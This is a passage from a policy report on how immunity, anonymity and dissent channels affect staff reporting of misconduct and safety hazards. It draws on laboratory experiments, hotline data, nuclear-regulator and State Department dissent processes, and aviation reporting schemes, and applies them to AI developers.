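A reviewer at an AI developer should be willing to look into much weaker reports than the Hamburg prosecutors were. If missing a real problem does ten times as much harm as a wasted inquiry, an inquiry is worthwhile whenever the report has more than a 1 in 11 chance (about 9%) of being true. By that standard, a channel in which 42% of reports were false would still be well worth running. The greater danger is that reviewers start to assume protected staff are exaggerating. A company could guard against this by showing reviewers how often past reports turned out to be true.

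### Whether more reports deterred misconduct

The ban on dismissal did not reduce misconduct in the main comparison. Employers with weak performers misbehaved 38% of the time without protection and 39% with it. Among employers with strong performers, the rate rose from 42% to 56%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The size of the fine may explain much of this, because better reporting cannot deter much when the penalty is so close to the gain. With a gain of 50 and a fine of 60, misconduct was profitable on average unless employers were caught more than 83% of the time. Prosecutors detected 71% of misconduct without protection and 62% with it, so an employer who cared only about money had reason to misbehave either way.

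Two further treatments gave more encouraging results. Mechtenberg and colleagues made replacement workers no more productive than weak performers, so employers no longer had a business reason to dismiss anyone. True reports by weak performers rose from 48% to 95% under the ban, and misconduct by their employers fell from 50% to 32%. Prosecutors again investigated a smaller share of reports, 65% instead of 94%. Protection can therefore deter misconduct, but the effect depended on how productive replacement workers were, which no company policy would control.

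A wage of 40 points was worth only about €2.70, and it was paid only if the computer later picked that round. Such small stakes are a weak test of how someone behaves when a career is at risk, though notably 30% of strong performers who reported lost even this small wage.

### Leniency for people who offend together

Leniency experiments are more relevant to whether immunity shields misconduct, because the people who report are guilty. They usually concern cartels, which are groups of firms that agree to keep prices high. An authority offers a cartel member a reduced penalty, or none, for reporting the group.

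Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2008), in *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust*, compared several such policies in the laboratory. Fines without leniency led to fewer cartels, but the cartels that formed charged higher prices. According to the version published in 2012, participants used the fines to punish each other, even at their own expense. A member who undercut the agreed price therefore risked having an angry partner report the cartel.

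Leniency strengthened deterrence further. This matters for the objection that forgiving people who confess encourages wrongdoing, since here the promise of leniency made people less likely to offend. However, the cartels that survived were more stable. Bigoni and colleagues think their members expected to be worse off after a betrayal, because under leniency convicted groups were less likely to re-form and prices after a conviction were lower.

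This kind of deterrence depends on having partners, because a person deciding whether to join a cartel has to consider that another member may confess first. The engineer who left internet access on was working alone, so no partner could report it before she did, and full forgiveness would only have removed her punishment. The cartel results are more relevant to a team that agrees to skip a safety test before a deadline, since each member would know that any of the others could report the agreement and escape the penalty.

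Forgiveness can also benefit the more powerful member of a group. Suppose a team lead had told the engineer to leave the access on. The lead could report first, describe it as the engineer's decision and keep his statement out of any case against him, while the company used it against her. Use immunity allows this as easily as leniency does. The reviewer should therefore hear everyone involved before the company acts on anyone's account.

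A company might prefer to exclude ringleaders from the promise. When Bigoni and colleagues did this in an experimental market, about as many groups offended as before, but prices rose, so those groups did more harm. Such a market is very different from agent tests, and I would not give the comparison much weight, but it suggests that an exclusion that looks fair can still do harm.

Rewards had the largest effect. When participants could earn money by reporting cartels, they did so systematically, and prices fell to the competitive level. Mechtenberg and colleagues cite two other laboratory experiments, one by Butler, Serra and Spagnolo and one by Schmolke and Utikal, which also found that money increases whistleblowing. But paying staff to confess their own breaches would reward the breaches, so a developer would do better to pay for reports of hazards the reporter did not cause.

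Reuben and Stephenson found less reporting of misbehaviour in groups that formed themselves than in groups that experimenters put together. Researchers who choose to work with friends may be similarly reluctant to report each other, whatever the company promises.

### Recording some complaints at random

The strongest field evidence comes from a survey in which a recorded complaint did not prove that the worker had made one. For *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) worked with a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. Outside working hours, interviewers phoned 2,245 workers from two of its plants and asked whether their line supervisor had threatened, physically harmed or sexually harassed them in the past year. The researchers randomly assigned workers to answer either directly or under a method called hard garbling.

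Under hard garbling, the computer records every "yes" correctly but changes one in five "no" answers to "yes". Suppose 1,000 workers take part and 60 of them say that their supervisor harmed them. The computer changes 188 of the other 940 answers, so the record shows 248 complaints, of which only 60, or 24%, are real. If a supervisor got hold of the record and punished everyone with a "yes", about three in four of those punished would not have complained.

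The company can still work out how common the problem is:

share who really complained = (share recorded as complaining − 0.2) / 0.8

In the example this is (0.248 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.06, or 60 workers in 1,000. If the computer decides separately for each person, random error will typically put the estimate of 60 off by about 15. Boudreau and colleagues reduced this error by setting in advance how many answers in each batch the computer would automatically record as complaints. If that number is set at 200 of the 1,000, the typical error falls to about 4. On a safety team of 50 with three real complaints, separate decisions would give a typical error of more than three people, which makes the estimate nearly useless, while setting the number in advance would keep the error below one. But anyone who obtains the records and knows the set number can infer more about who complained.

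In an older method, each respondent rolls a die in private and says "yes" on certain numbers whatever the truth. This fails if nervous people ignore the die and say "no", because a "yes" then becomes incriminating again. With hard garbling, respondents cannot undo the protection in this way, though they have to trust that the computer works as the interviewer describes.

### How much reporting rose

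The table shows the share of workers who reported each kind of harassment in the standard survey, and the increase that Boudreau and colleagues attribute to hard garbling.

| Harassment by the supervisor | Standard survey | Increase | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 points | 45% |
| Physical | 1.5% | 4.4 points | 290% |
| Sexual | 1.8% | 4.8 points | 271% |

The relative increases are large partly because so few workers reported harassment when asked directly. In absolute terms, four or five more workers in every 100 reported each kind of harassment, and all three increases were statistically significant.

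The researchers also tried having interviewers chat with workers to build trust, and leaving out questions that identified the worker's team and supervisor. Neither had a clear effect on its own. This is weak evidence that anonymity doesn't help, because the interviewers had reached these workers on phone numbers from the company's HR department, so leaving out those questions was unlikely to convince them that they were anonymous.

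Workers may have responded to the method and also to the reassuring script, which told them that the system was "set up so that it's safe to report an issue". Two checks suggest that the method itself mattered. First, about 9% of those who heard the explanation got at least one comprehension question wrong. When the researchers counted all of those workers as having said "no", the increases were still between 3.6 and 3.8 points. Second, they asked everyone directly about another sensitive subject, supervisors obstructing requests for leave, and hard garbling made no difference to the answers. If the script had simply made workers more trusting, they should have reported more on that question too. Boudreau and colleagues still regard the matter as unsettled, and suggest testing the same script with only one forced "yes" in 100.

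Some of the extra reports could be false. The researchers assumed that none were, because complaining carries a stigma, and checked this indirectly. Workers with at least eight years of schooling are more likely to become supervisors, so they have more to gain from discrediting one, but reports did not consistently increase more among them. False reports were also less tempting than in Hamburg, because the company received only totals and no individual supervisor faced punishment. A developer that used such a survey to decide on promotions would give staff a new reason to lie.

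Victims were often isolated. In teams where at least one worker reported sexual harassment, the estimated chance that a second did so was 8%, and for threats it was 17%. A reviewer who waits for a second complaint before acting would miss most of these cases. Such a reviewer could also easily miss a problem with an overnight agent run that only one engineer knows about.

### Deniable answers about one's own breaches

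An AI developer could use hard garbling to ask staff whether they had skipped a required safety step in the past three months. An engineer who answered "yes" would have some protection even if her manager saw the record, because that answer would be poor evidence against her. In this respect the method works like use immunity, but the protection comes from probability rather than from the company's promise about how it will use her answer.

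The protection weakens when breaches are common. If half the staff had skipped the step, 83% of the recorded "yes" answers would be true. The company could also check the logs of everyone recorded as saying "yes" and find the engineer's run. To prevent this, the company would have to promise not to use survey answers to choose whose logs to inspect, which is a form of derivative-use immunity.

The company could learn from a survey of this kind that staff often skip the step, and that it should therefore block internet access automatically. But it could not learn which agent was connected to a stranger's server that morning, so it would still need a channel where the engineer can give details.

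### What a test of use immunity would have to vary

The ban on dismissal in Hamburg protected innocent witnesses from retaliation. Leniency reduced the penalty for the offence, which makes it closer to transactional immunity, and hard garbling weakened the link between an answer and a person. None of these experiments tested use immunity, which would keep the penalty in place but bar the use of the reporter's statement to impose it. Cotten and Santore (2016) studied amnesty for teams that commit corporate fraud, but amnesty also forgives the offence. The experiments also did not vary whether the recipient of a report was independent, and the Hamburg prosecutor was always an outsider.

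Researchers could adapt the Hamburg game fairly easily. The employee, instead of the employer, would decide whether to break a rule for a small gain, and a computer log would reveal the breach with a known probability. Some players would have no protection, while others would have use immunity, derivative-use immunity or full forgiveness. Researchers could then compare how many people in each group broke the rule and how many confessed.

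Such a test should also measure how much people confess. The existing experiments record only whether someone reported, but the engineer could report her run and leave out that she knew the rule. Players could choose between a vague report and a full one, with the full report helping the group more and exposing its author to a larger penalty. A laboratory result would probably still overstate how candid staff at a real company would be, because the software would enforce the immunity perfectly, while staff have to trust their employer to do so.

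## Hotline records, staff surveys and dissent channels without immunity

Employees who use corporate hotlines can lose their jobs, a risk that nobody in the Hamburg laboratory faced. Like AI developers, companies with these hotlines generally offer anonymity and ban retaliation but don't grant immunity. Hotline records therefore give a rough idea of how much staff report without immunity, and so of how much more they could report with it.

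### Busy hotlines and later lawsuits

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded US firms. According to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*, the data came from NAVEX, the vendor whose software Anthropic uses for anonymous reports. NAVEX sells hotlines, so it benefits from evidence that they work, but Stubben and Welch are university professors.

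Firms that received more reports had fewer material lawsuits and government fines, and the amounts were smaller. In *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), Stubben and Welch gave figures from an earlier draft, which covered more than 900 companies' systems. Companies whose use of the system was one standard deviation higher had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the next year, or about one fewer for a company facing 30, and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years, they had 6.9% fewer lawsuits and paid 20.4% less. One standard deviation is roughly the difference between a typical company and one that uses its system more than five in six others do.

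Good management may explain both results, since a competent board might encourage staff to speak up and also avoid lawsuits for unrelated reasons. Stubben and Welch found that companies that used their systems more were older and more profitable, and that those with weaker corporate governance used them less. Companies that seemed to manipulate their earnings more also used their systems less. The two researchers allow that such companies may discourage reports, or that reports may prevent the manipulation.

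They have a good reply to the objection that companies with more reports may just have more wrongdoing. More wrongdoing should also lead to more lawsuits, which would hide any benefit from the hotline, yet they found fewer lawsuits. They also found no sign that busy internal systems lead to more reports to regulators, as some managers fear. But none of this accounts for the quality of management, and *Interview with George Washington University Professor Kyle Welch* (2019), a blog post by Constantine Cannon, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, goes too far in describing healthy systems as tending to make companies more profitable.

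A company could get much better evidence by advertising its hotline heavily at some randomly chosen sites and not at others. Even then, lawsuits would be an awkward measure of safety for an AI developer. A company that learns early about a dangerous agent might reduce lawsuits by fixing the agent, preparing its defence or keeping the incident quiet, but only fixing the agent makes anyone safer.

### What reaches a hotline

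NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. The median organisation received 1.65 reports per 100 employees, the highest rate NAVEX has recorded. At that rate, a developer with 2,000 staff would receive 33 a year. NAVEX leaves out organisations with fewer than 10 reports, which probably raises the median. The median was 1.06 for organisations that logged only reports from their phone and web lines, and 2.36 for those that also logged conversations, emails and other informal reports.

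Few of these reports are about the hazards that worry AI researchers. Nearly half concern workplace conduct, such as harassment and incivility, and only 0.69% concern the quality or safety of a product. At that rate, the developer with 2,000 staff would receive a report about product quality or safety roughly once every four years. An AI company's mix of reports would surely be different, but its board should not take a busy hotline as proof that safety warnings are reaching it.

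The safety reports that do arrive are unusually reliable. Investigators found 69% of product-safety reports and 64% of health and safety reports at least partly correct, compared with 45% for harassment and 32% for discrimination. Even 32% is far above the 1 in 11 chance of being correct that can justify an inquiry. Part of the gap may arise because investigators can often check a physical or technical fact more easily than they can settle a dispute over what someone meant. A warning that a new model's monitoring is too weak would be harder to confirm.

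### Anonymous and named reports

At the median organisation in NAVEX's data, 55% of reports were anonymous. Investigators confirmed 34% of anonymous reports and 50% of named ones. Confirmation rates varied more with how a report was submitted than with whether it was anonymous.

| Route | Anonymous | At least partly correct |
|---|---|---|
| Phone hotline | 50% | 33% |
| Web form | 71% | 39% |
| Other, mostly in person | 3% | 60% |

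Anonymity can't be the whole explanation, because web reports are more often anonymous than phone reports and also more often correct. People may also hide their names when they have little evidence. But NAVEX excludes cases that investigators closed for lack of information, many of which were probably anonymous, so the true gap in usefulness between named and anonymous reports may be wider than 16 points.

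Anonymous reporters are also hard to question. Only 31% returned to the system after reporting, so a reviewer who posts a follow-up question will usually get no answer. If the engineer who left internet access on had reported her run anonymously, the reviewer might never find out which package the agent had needed or whether other teams skip the same step. This is a practical argument for use immunity, which gives people a reason to put their names on reports.

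There are signs, though, that fewer staff are giving their names when they report. Littler, a law firm, cites a 2026 report by another hotline company, Ethico, in which the number of reporters who identified themselves fell by 5%, the largest one-year reversal in Ethico's data. Gregory Keating of Littler blames job insecurity, general instability and fear of retaliation. NAVEX's own figure rose by only one percentage point in 2025, so it is too early to call this a strong trend.

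Hotlines are also slow. NAVEX's median time to close a case rose from 21 days to 28 in 2025. That may be acceptable for a complaint about a rude manager, but it is too long for a warning about an AI agent that is still running.

### Disclosures about oneself

NAVEX's 24 categories sort reports by subject, so they don't show how many people reported their own breaches. The closest figures are for conflict-of-interest disclosures, in which employees tell the company about things like outside jobs, investments and personal relationships. The median was 3.80 disclosures per 100 employees, more than twice the rate of ordinary reports.

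Employees evidently will sometimes give a company unwelcome information about themselves. But companies commonly require these disclosures, and someone who discloses a second job usually hopes for permission to keep it, whereas the engineer would be admitting something she can no longer undo. A developer could still borrow part of the idea by adding a question to the form that staff complete after each agent test: "Did you skip or change any required step?" An honest yes would then be a routine answer rather than a confession. Without some protection, though, the engineer would have to choose between admitting the breach and lying in writing.

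### Why witnesses keep quiet

Hotline records leave out employees who said nothing, so researchers use surveys to study them. The Institute of Business Ethics' *Bullying and sexual harassment go unreported as employees fear retaliation* (2024) describes a survey of 12,000 employees in 16 countries. In the year before the survey, 25% had been aware of conduct that broke the law or their employer's ethical standards, and 64% of those had raised it. The institute chose respondents to reflect the working population, which makes the survey more informative than one that relies on volunteers.

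Other surveys give lower figures. Wetherell and Pendell's *Only 4 in 10 Employees Report Unethical Behavior* puts the reporting rate at 40%, using data from the polling company Gallup. Different definitions may explain part of the difference. The Institute of Business Ethics counts people who spoke to management, to another appropriate person or through any other mechanism, so an informal conversation with a supervisor is enough. Ethisphere's *When Retaliation Silences Speak-Up Culture* finds that more than 85% of employees say they would report misconduct, but fewer than half of those who see it do so. Ethisphere sells assessments of workplace culture and benefits from finding a large gap, but Gallup also finds that far more people plan to report than do. Developers should therefore be wary of a staff survey that asks only whether people would use the channel.

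People who keep quiet give two main reasons, and some may hold both. In the Institute's survey, 34% feared for their jobs and 34% doubted that their organisation would act. Immunity addresses only the fear, and it could increase the doubt if colleagues see someone admit a breach and then see no consequence. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) reports that many employees already doubt that their companies punish misconduct, or expect executives to overlook misconduct that benefits the business. A developer that grants immunity should therefore tell staff what it fixed after each report, as far as it can without identifying anyone.

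These percentages allow a crude estimate of how much protection could increase reporting. If 36% of witnesses stay silent and about a third of those fear for their jobs, fear contributes to the silence of roughly 12 in every 100 witnesses. A promise that completely removed this fear might raise the reporting rate from 64% to about 76%, assuming that people know their own reasons and that nothing else would have stopped them. Most of these witnesses probably saw somebody else's misconduct. Among people who would have to report their own misconduct, the reporting rate is presumably much lower and the possible gain larger, but no survey here measures either.

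### How common retaliation is

In the Institute's survey, 46% of employees who spoke up said they had suffered retaliation or some other personal disadvantage as a result. Jaeger reports the same figure from surveys in 2020 and 2023 by ECI, a research group on workplace ethics. Because two organisations got the same result from different samples, it is unlikely to be a fluke of one questionnaire. But the figure measures what employees believe happened to them, and the Institute's wording is broad enough to include being snubbed by a manager as well as being dismissed.

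By contrast, only 1.2% of the reports in NAVEX's data alleged retaliation, and investigators confirmed 16% of those. These figures are weak evidence that employees exaggerate, because someone whose employer has punished her for using a hotline has little reason to use it again, and many of the people in the surveys had spoken to a manager and never used a hotline. The low confirmation rate is also ambiguous, since retaliation depends on a manager's motive and the investigator usually works for the same employer. NAVEX itself warns boards that few retaliation reports do not necessarily mean a low risk.

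Groups that experience more retaliation are not always less willing to report. Employees aged 18 to 34 were the most likely to raise concerns (70%, against 54% of those aged 55 and over) and also the most likely to say they had suffered retaliation for it (52% against 33%). In Britain, reported retaliation fell from 45% to 29% between 2021 and 2024, while the share who spoke up rose from 55% to 63%. This is consistent with a lower risk of retaliation encouraging reporting, but two surveys of one country cannot rule out other causes.

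Outten & Golden's *National Survey Signals Workplace Ethics Are Near an Inflection Point* (2026) suggests that the fear persists. One-third of the more than 1,000 Americans surveyed feared negative consequences from reporting misconduct. The law firm that commissioned the survey represents employees and has an interest in the subject. Staff also need to be able to find and use the channel. Only 61% of employees in the Institute's survey said their organisation provided a confidential way to report. Soltes's field study of almost 250 firms, cited in *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire*, found at least one obstacle in 20% of cases.

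### What AI staff know about their own channels

No comparable survey of AI developers' staff exists, and the available evidence is mostly interviews. *Call on AI Companies*, a campaign statement urging developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, draws on conversations with current and former insiders at frontier companies. Many of them did not know, understand or trust their employer's reporting system. One said "I'm not well-informed about our company's whistleblowing procedures" and added that asking about them directly felt uncomfortable. Others expected a report to achieve nothing or to make their working lives harder.

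These interviews show that some staff distrust their channels, but not how many. People who agree to talk to a campaign about whistleblowing are probably more worried than their colleagues. AIWI has also invited insiders to take a survey and to book interviews under an email alias. That should encourage frightened people to take part, but the participants are still volunteers, and AIWI does not appear to have published results.

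Employees are uncomfortable asking Compliance whether immunity covers a skipped safety step, because asking gives them away. A company could solve this problem cheaply. It should publish the terms where anyone can read them without logging in, and include worked examples such as the engineer's overnight run. It could also hire an outside firm to ask all staff whether they know who reads a report and what that person may do with it.

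AIWI has separately examined six cases of named AI and technology whistleblowers. All six tried internal channels before going outside the company, and every case eventually led to some change there. AIWI chose cases that were already public, so the sample overstates how often internal reporting fails and could reinforce the belief that only publicity works.

### The nuclear regulator's dissent process

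The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a formal process that lets employees and contractors file a differing professional opinion about an established technical, legal or policy position, even if that position breaks no rule. Most corporate hotlines handle this kind of disagreement badly. *Chillin' at the NRC* (Lochbaum, 2015) describes an earlier route, in which staff assigned to review a draft can formally decline to concur with it.

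Once the agency accepts a differing opinion, an ad hoc panel usually examines it, and the dissenter can propose names for one of the panel's three seats. The panel makes recommendations to a senior manager, normally the head of the responsible office or region, who decides. A dissenter who loses can appeal to the agency's top staff official. This process would give a researcher who thinks a model's monitoring is too weak much more than OpenAI's safety track does, because somebody has to judge whether she is right. But it is only partly independent, because the manager who first decides may also be responsible for the position she disputes.

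For a long time it was also slow. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's 2000 audit, *Review of NRC’s Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program*, found that only one of the seven offices it examined met the suggested deadlines for the less formal type of dissent then in use. Formal opinions could take years to resolve. At that pace, a developer that releases models every few months would replace a disputed model before anyone ruled on the dissent.

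How often dissenters win is unclear. The NRC (2014) said it was the only agency with a similar process that made summaries of its decisions public, so an outsider could use them to count successful dissents. Counting would take some judgement, since a panel can reject a dissenter's main argument and still recommend a change she wanted. A low success rate would not prove the process unfair, because the original decisions may often have been sound.

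### Whether dissent harmed careers at the NRC

The auditors in 2000 also found a strong perception among staff that filing a dissent would harm their careers. In 2014 the agency surveyed the 12 dissenters who still worked there and was pleased with their feedback, though it also promised to address "real and perceived negative consequences". The survey excluded any dissenters who had left because their careers had suffered.

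The results of a later survey appear much worse. According to Utility Dive, every respondent who had used the process felt excluded from work activities and passed over for advancement. But Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* cautions that the 2016 figures could reflect a single person. This caution is persuasive because the Union campaigns on nuclear safety and had good reason to use the result. When the NRC (2018) released the underlying study, it removed the number of responses because the group was so small that readers might identify its members.

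Any AI developer would face the same difficulty. If five people a year use a channel, the company cannot publish much about how it treated them without revealing who they are. An outside auditor could compare their ratings and promotions with those of similar colleagues and publish only a conclusion. Pay and promotion records would also be better evidence than asking people whether they felt passed over. With only five people, though, even a large difference could be due to chance.

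Agency-wide surveys are more informative because far more people took part. In 2015, 68% of NRC staff said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation, and 77% said it was safe to speak up. One in five had heard of someone in the previous year who got a negative reaction after raising a differing view.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* reports that only 15% of staff would be willing to raise a safety concern through the differing opinion process. Fear probably explains only part of this, since 68% said they could raise any concern safely. Many of the other 85% may have preferred to talk to a supervisor before starting a formal dispute. Still, 53% said their co-workers would not use the non-concurrence process, which is meant to be a routine part of reviewing a draft.

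These figures are more than a decade old, and the agency has tried to improve. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018) reports on a review that the Office of Enforcement began in March 2018, and a later revision of the rules drew on the study of reprisals. The surveys can't show whether staff trust the process more today.

Use immunity would have done little for most of these dissenters, because they had no breach to admit. They would have gained more if someone outside their office had decided the technical question and their next few performance ratings.

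### The State Department's Dissent Channel

The US State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War, so that diplomats could send disagreements about foreign policy to senior officials without their superiors blocking them. Under the department's Foreign Affairs Manual, the Policy Planning Staff distributes each message and coordinates a substantive reply, normally within 30 to 60 working days. The manual also forbids reprisals. Policy Planning works for the Secretary of State, whose policy the dissenter is usually criticising, so the channel guarantees access to senior officials but not an independent ruling.

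In July 2021, 23 staff at the US embassy in Kabul used the State Department's dissent channel to warn that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left. Secretary of State Antony Blinken read the cable and replied. The Taliban entered Kabul on 15 August. The cable reached the right person quickly, as reports to many hotlines do not, but outsiders can't easily tell how much it changed the evacuation plans.

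It is hard to judge whether the State Department answers dissent properly, partly because the department keeps these messages secret. In 2023 it let the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee read the Kabul cable, with the signers' names removed, after he threatened to hold Secretary of State Antony Blinken in contempt. Blinken had objected that diplomats would be less candid if they expected Congress to read their dissents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes summaries of its decisions on dissents, which makes its handling of them easier to judge but may deter people who want to stay anonymous. An AI developer could publish the number of dissents, how long each took and whether the decision changed, while keeping the messages private.

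There is no reliable success rate for the State Department's dissent channel, and the best-known cases are a poor guide because they came out through leaks or political disputes. They do show that a promise against reprisals may not bind everyone with power over the dissenter. In 2017, about 1,000 diplomats signed a dissent against President Trump's travel ban. The department's manual protected them from reprisals by their managers, but the White House press secretary said that they should "either get with the program or they can go".

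## Aviation, rail and hospital reporting schemes that limit punishment

Pilots and air traffic controllers who report a near miss often have a breach of their own to admit, which was rarely true of the diplomats and nuclear agency staff who used dissent channels. Since the 1970s, regulators have offered these pilots and controllers limited protection from punishment, and the resulting schemes are the closest thing to a long trial of use immunity in the workplace. A scheme could produce more reports without improving safety, or improve safety while letting some people escape a penalty they deserved, so its effects on reporting, safety and deserved penalties each need separate evidence.

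### Why NASA receives pilots' reports

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles Airport, near Washington, and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

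The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation and fines pilots or suspends their licences, set up a reporting programme in spring 1975. Its power to punish gave pilots reason to hesitate before reporting their own mistakes to it. An official chronology quoted in a blog post, *FAA History Lesson* (2008), mentions fears that the programme would not provide genuine immunity. In August 1975 the FAA agreed that NASA would receive the reports instead. *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* notes that NASA was a research organisation with no regulatory or enforcement authority. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

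The FAA still funds the system, but NASA is independent because it controls the reports. The FAA has agreed not to ask for them, and NASA has agreed not to hand them over.

A pilot describes the incident on a form whose identification strip carries the pilot's name and contact details. Two analysts screen each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, and one may telephone the pilot with questions. NASA then returns the strip as a dated receipt and keeps no copy. It removes any details that could identify the pilot or anyone else in the account, then destroys the original report.

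The phone call lets NASA get answers to follow-up questions, which anonymous hotlines usually can't do because few anonymous reporters come back. NASA keeps the reporter's name only until it has the answers it needs, so it would have no name to hand over if someone later demanded it. The FAA stated in 2021 that nobody had breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management, though the FAA has an obvious interest in reassuring pilots.

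NASA leaves the names on reports of crimes and accidents. It sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board and the FAA. NASA tells people not to submit such reports. An AI developer should not copy this rule unchanged. In the case of the engineer who left internet access on, an agent connected to another company's server. That might count as a crime, so under NASA's rule the reviewer would have to send prosecutors her report with her name on it.

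### The ban on using reports and the waiver of penalties

The FAA makes two separate promises to people who report, both set out in its 2021 guidance, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, which NASA still cited in April 2026.

The FAA promises not to use a report, or any information derived from it, in an enforcement action, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. This derivative-use immunity still allows the FAA to act if it learns of the violation in another way, for example from radar.

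The other promise applies when the FAA does have its own evidence. It may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA had not found the person in violation of aviation rules in the previous five years.
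- The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they became aware of it or should have.

The returned strip proves the date of the report. A pilot can send NASA any number of reports, but a pilot found to have committed a violation cannot receive another waiver for five years. The waiver is also less secure than the ban on using reports, because the ban is in a federal regulation, while the waiver is a policy in a document that the FAA says does not have the force of law.

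A report in NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026) describes a private pilot flying up the California coast who called the approach controllers at least four times and got no answer. The pilot descended to pass under Monterey's controlled airspace, lost track of where its core began and flew half a mile into it for about a minute. The pilot blamed their own loss of awareness and their choice to fly under the airspace instead of over it. They also blamed poor radio reception south of Carmel and suggested putting a radio transceiver on a ridge there.

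If the FAA had spotted the incursion on radar, it could record a violation, but it would not suspend the pilot's licence if the pilot met the conditions. If the pilot had flown through the airspace on purpose, the FAA could suspend the licence based on the radar evidence, but it still could not use the pilot's account.

Derivative-use immunity only removes the penalty for reporting, whereas the waiver makes a pilot who reports better off than one who says nothing, because it protects the pilot from a penalty if the FAA learns of the violation some other way. The waiver probably weakens deterrence only slightly, since it covers only inadvertent violations, and penalties have less effect on people who did not choose to break the rule.

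The engineer would not qualify for a waiver, because she knowingly broke the rule. But the ban on using reports has no exclusion for deliberate breaches, so under the FAA's terms her admission "I knew the rule" could not be used in any case against her.

### What fifty years of US reports can show

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. In June 2026 it received 11,992, including 5,792 from airline and air-taxi pilots, 432 from controllers and 289 from mechanics. It has received over 2.3 million reports since 1976.

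These numbers show that many people will report their own mistakes when they have this protection, but not how many would have done so without it, because the protection was there from the start. Some of the growth has other causes. Airlines that collect their own safety reports can send NASA electronic copies, and the number of reports also rises and falls with the amount of flying. It fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the fleet.

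The number of reports is also a poor measure of how safe flying is. NASA warns that the several thousand altitude deviations reported to it each year could be more than half of all that occur or only a small fraction. An area may have many reported near misses simply because its pilots know about the scheme.

Following individual warnings gives better evidence on safety. In its first quarter of operation, ASRS issued 130 alerts about possible hazards. Billings, a NASA researcher, recorded that the FAA and others had replied to 108 of them and were taking action on 70. In response to more recent alerts, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that pilots might not see in bad weather, and the FAA corrected a discrepancy between two charts. These are real improvements, but nobody can say whether any of them prevented a crash, and NASA calls the number of accidents prevented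 "unknowable".

NASA cannot order anyone to fix the problems reported to it. In the same 2026 newsletter as the Monterey pilot's report, an air traffic controller describes a jet approaching Teterboro, near New York, on a collision course with a small aircraft that was not talking to either controller. The controller begs for someone to review the approach and writes that "controllers have been screaming about this for years". NASA does not verify the reports it publishes, but if the controller is right, a confidential and non-punitive channel had not been enough to get the problem fixed.

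NASA's figures do not show how many pilots kept their licences because of the waiver, and NASA could hardly count them because it does not keep their names. The FAA could count these pilots from its enforcement files. It should do so, because the same files would show whether pilots who benefit from the waiver commit further violations.

### Denmark's experience of losing and restoring protection

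Denmark's aviation authority collected reports for years without promising to keep them secret. In 1997 the country's freedom of information act forced the authority to reveal their contents. By 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, according to a presentation by Christensen (2007), an official at the authority, in *Learning from Incidents*.

In 2000 the chairman of the Danish air traffic controllers' association explained on prime-time television that controllers were not reporting incidents in which aircraft came too close together because they feared sanctions, especially if they were partly at fault. Parliament unanimously changed the law the following year. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) explains that from August 2001 staff had to report safety occurrences, the authorities could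 not disclose the reports, and nobody could prosecute the staff who filed them on the basis of those reports.

The increase was largest in air traffic control. GAIN Working Group E, an international group of aviation safety specialists, published the figures from Naviair, Denmark's air traffic control provider.

| Danish reports | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| All air traffic control reports | 15 in the last year | 980 in the first year |
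| Aircraft too close together | 15 in the last year | 40–50 in the first year |
| Operational reports, mostly about flights | Earlier voluntary system | Over 75% more |

The rise from 15 to 980 reports exaggerates the effect on candour, because the new rules also required controllers to report many smaller events. Reports of aircraft coming too close together are a better measure. These roughly tripled, but the number of incidents is unlikely to have tripled too, so Danish controllers had probably been hiding most of them before the change.

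It is much harder to say how much of the rise came from protection against punishment, because the law also made it an offence not to report. Naviair also briefed its controllers, introduced electronic forms and set up a department of six investigators and recording specialists, who told those who filed reports what they had found. Any of these could have increased reporting. The earlier fall is easier to interpret, because the only comparable change in 1997 seems to have been that reports became public. It suggests that people report less when outsiders can read their reports, which is more direct evidence for confidentiality than for immunity.

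The increase in reporting lasted. The authority received 3,617 reports in 2002 and was still averaging about 3,700 a year in early 2007, so curiosity about a new system alone does not explain the initial rise.

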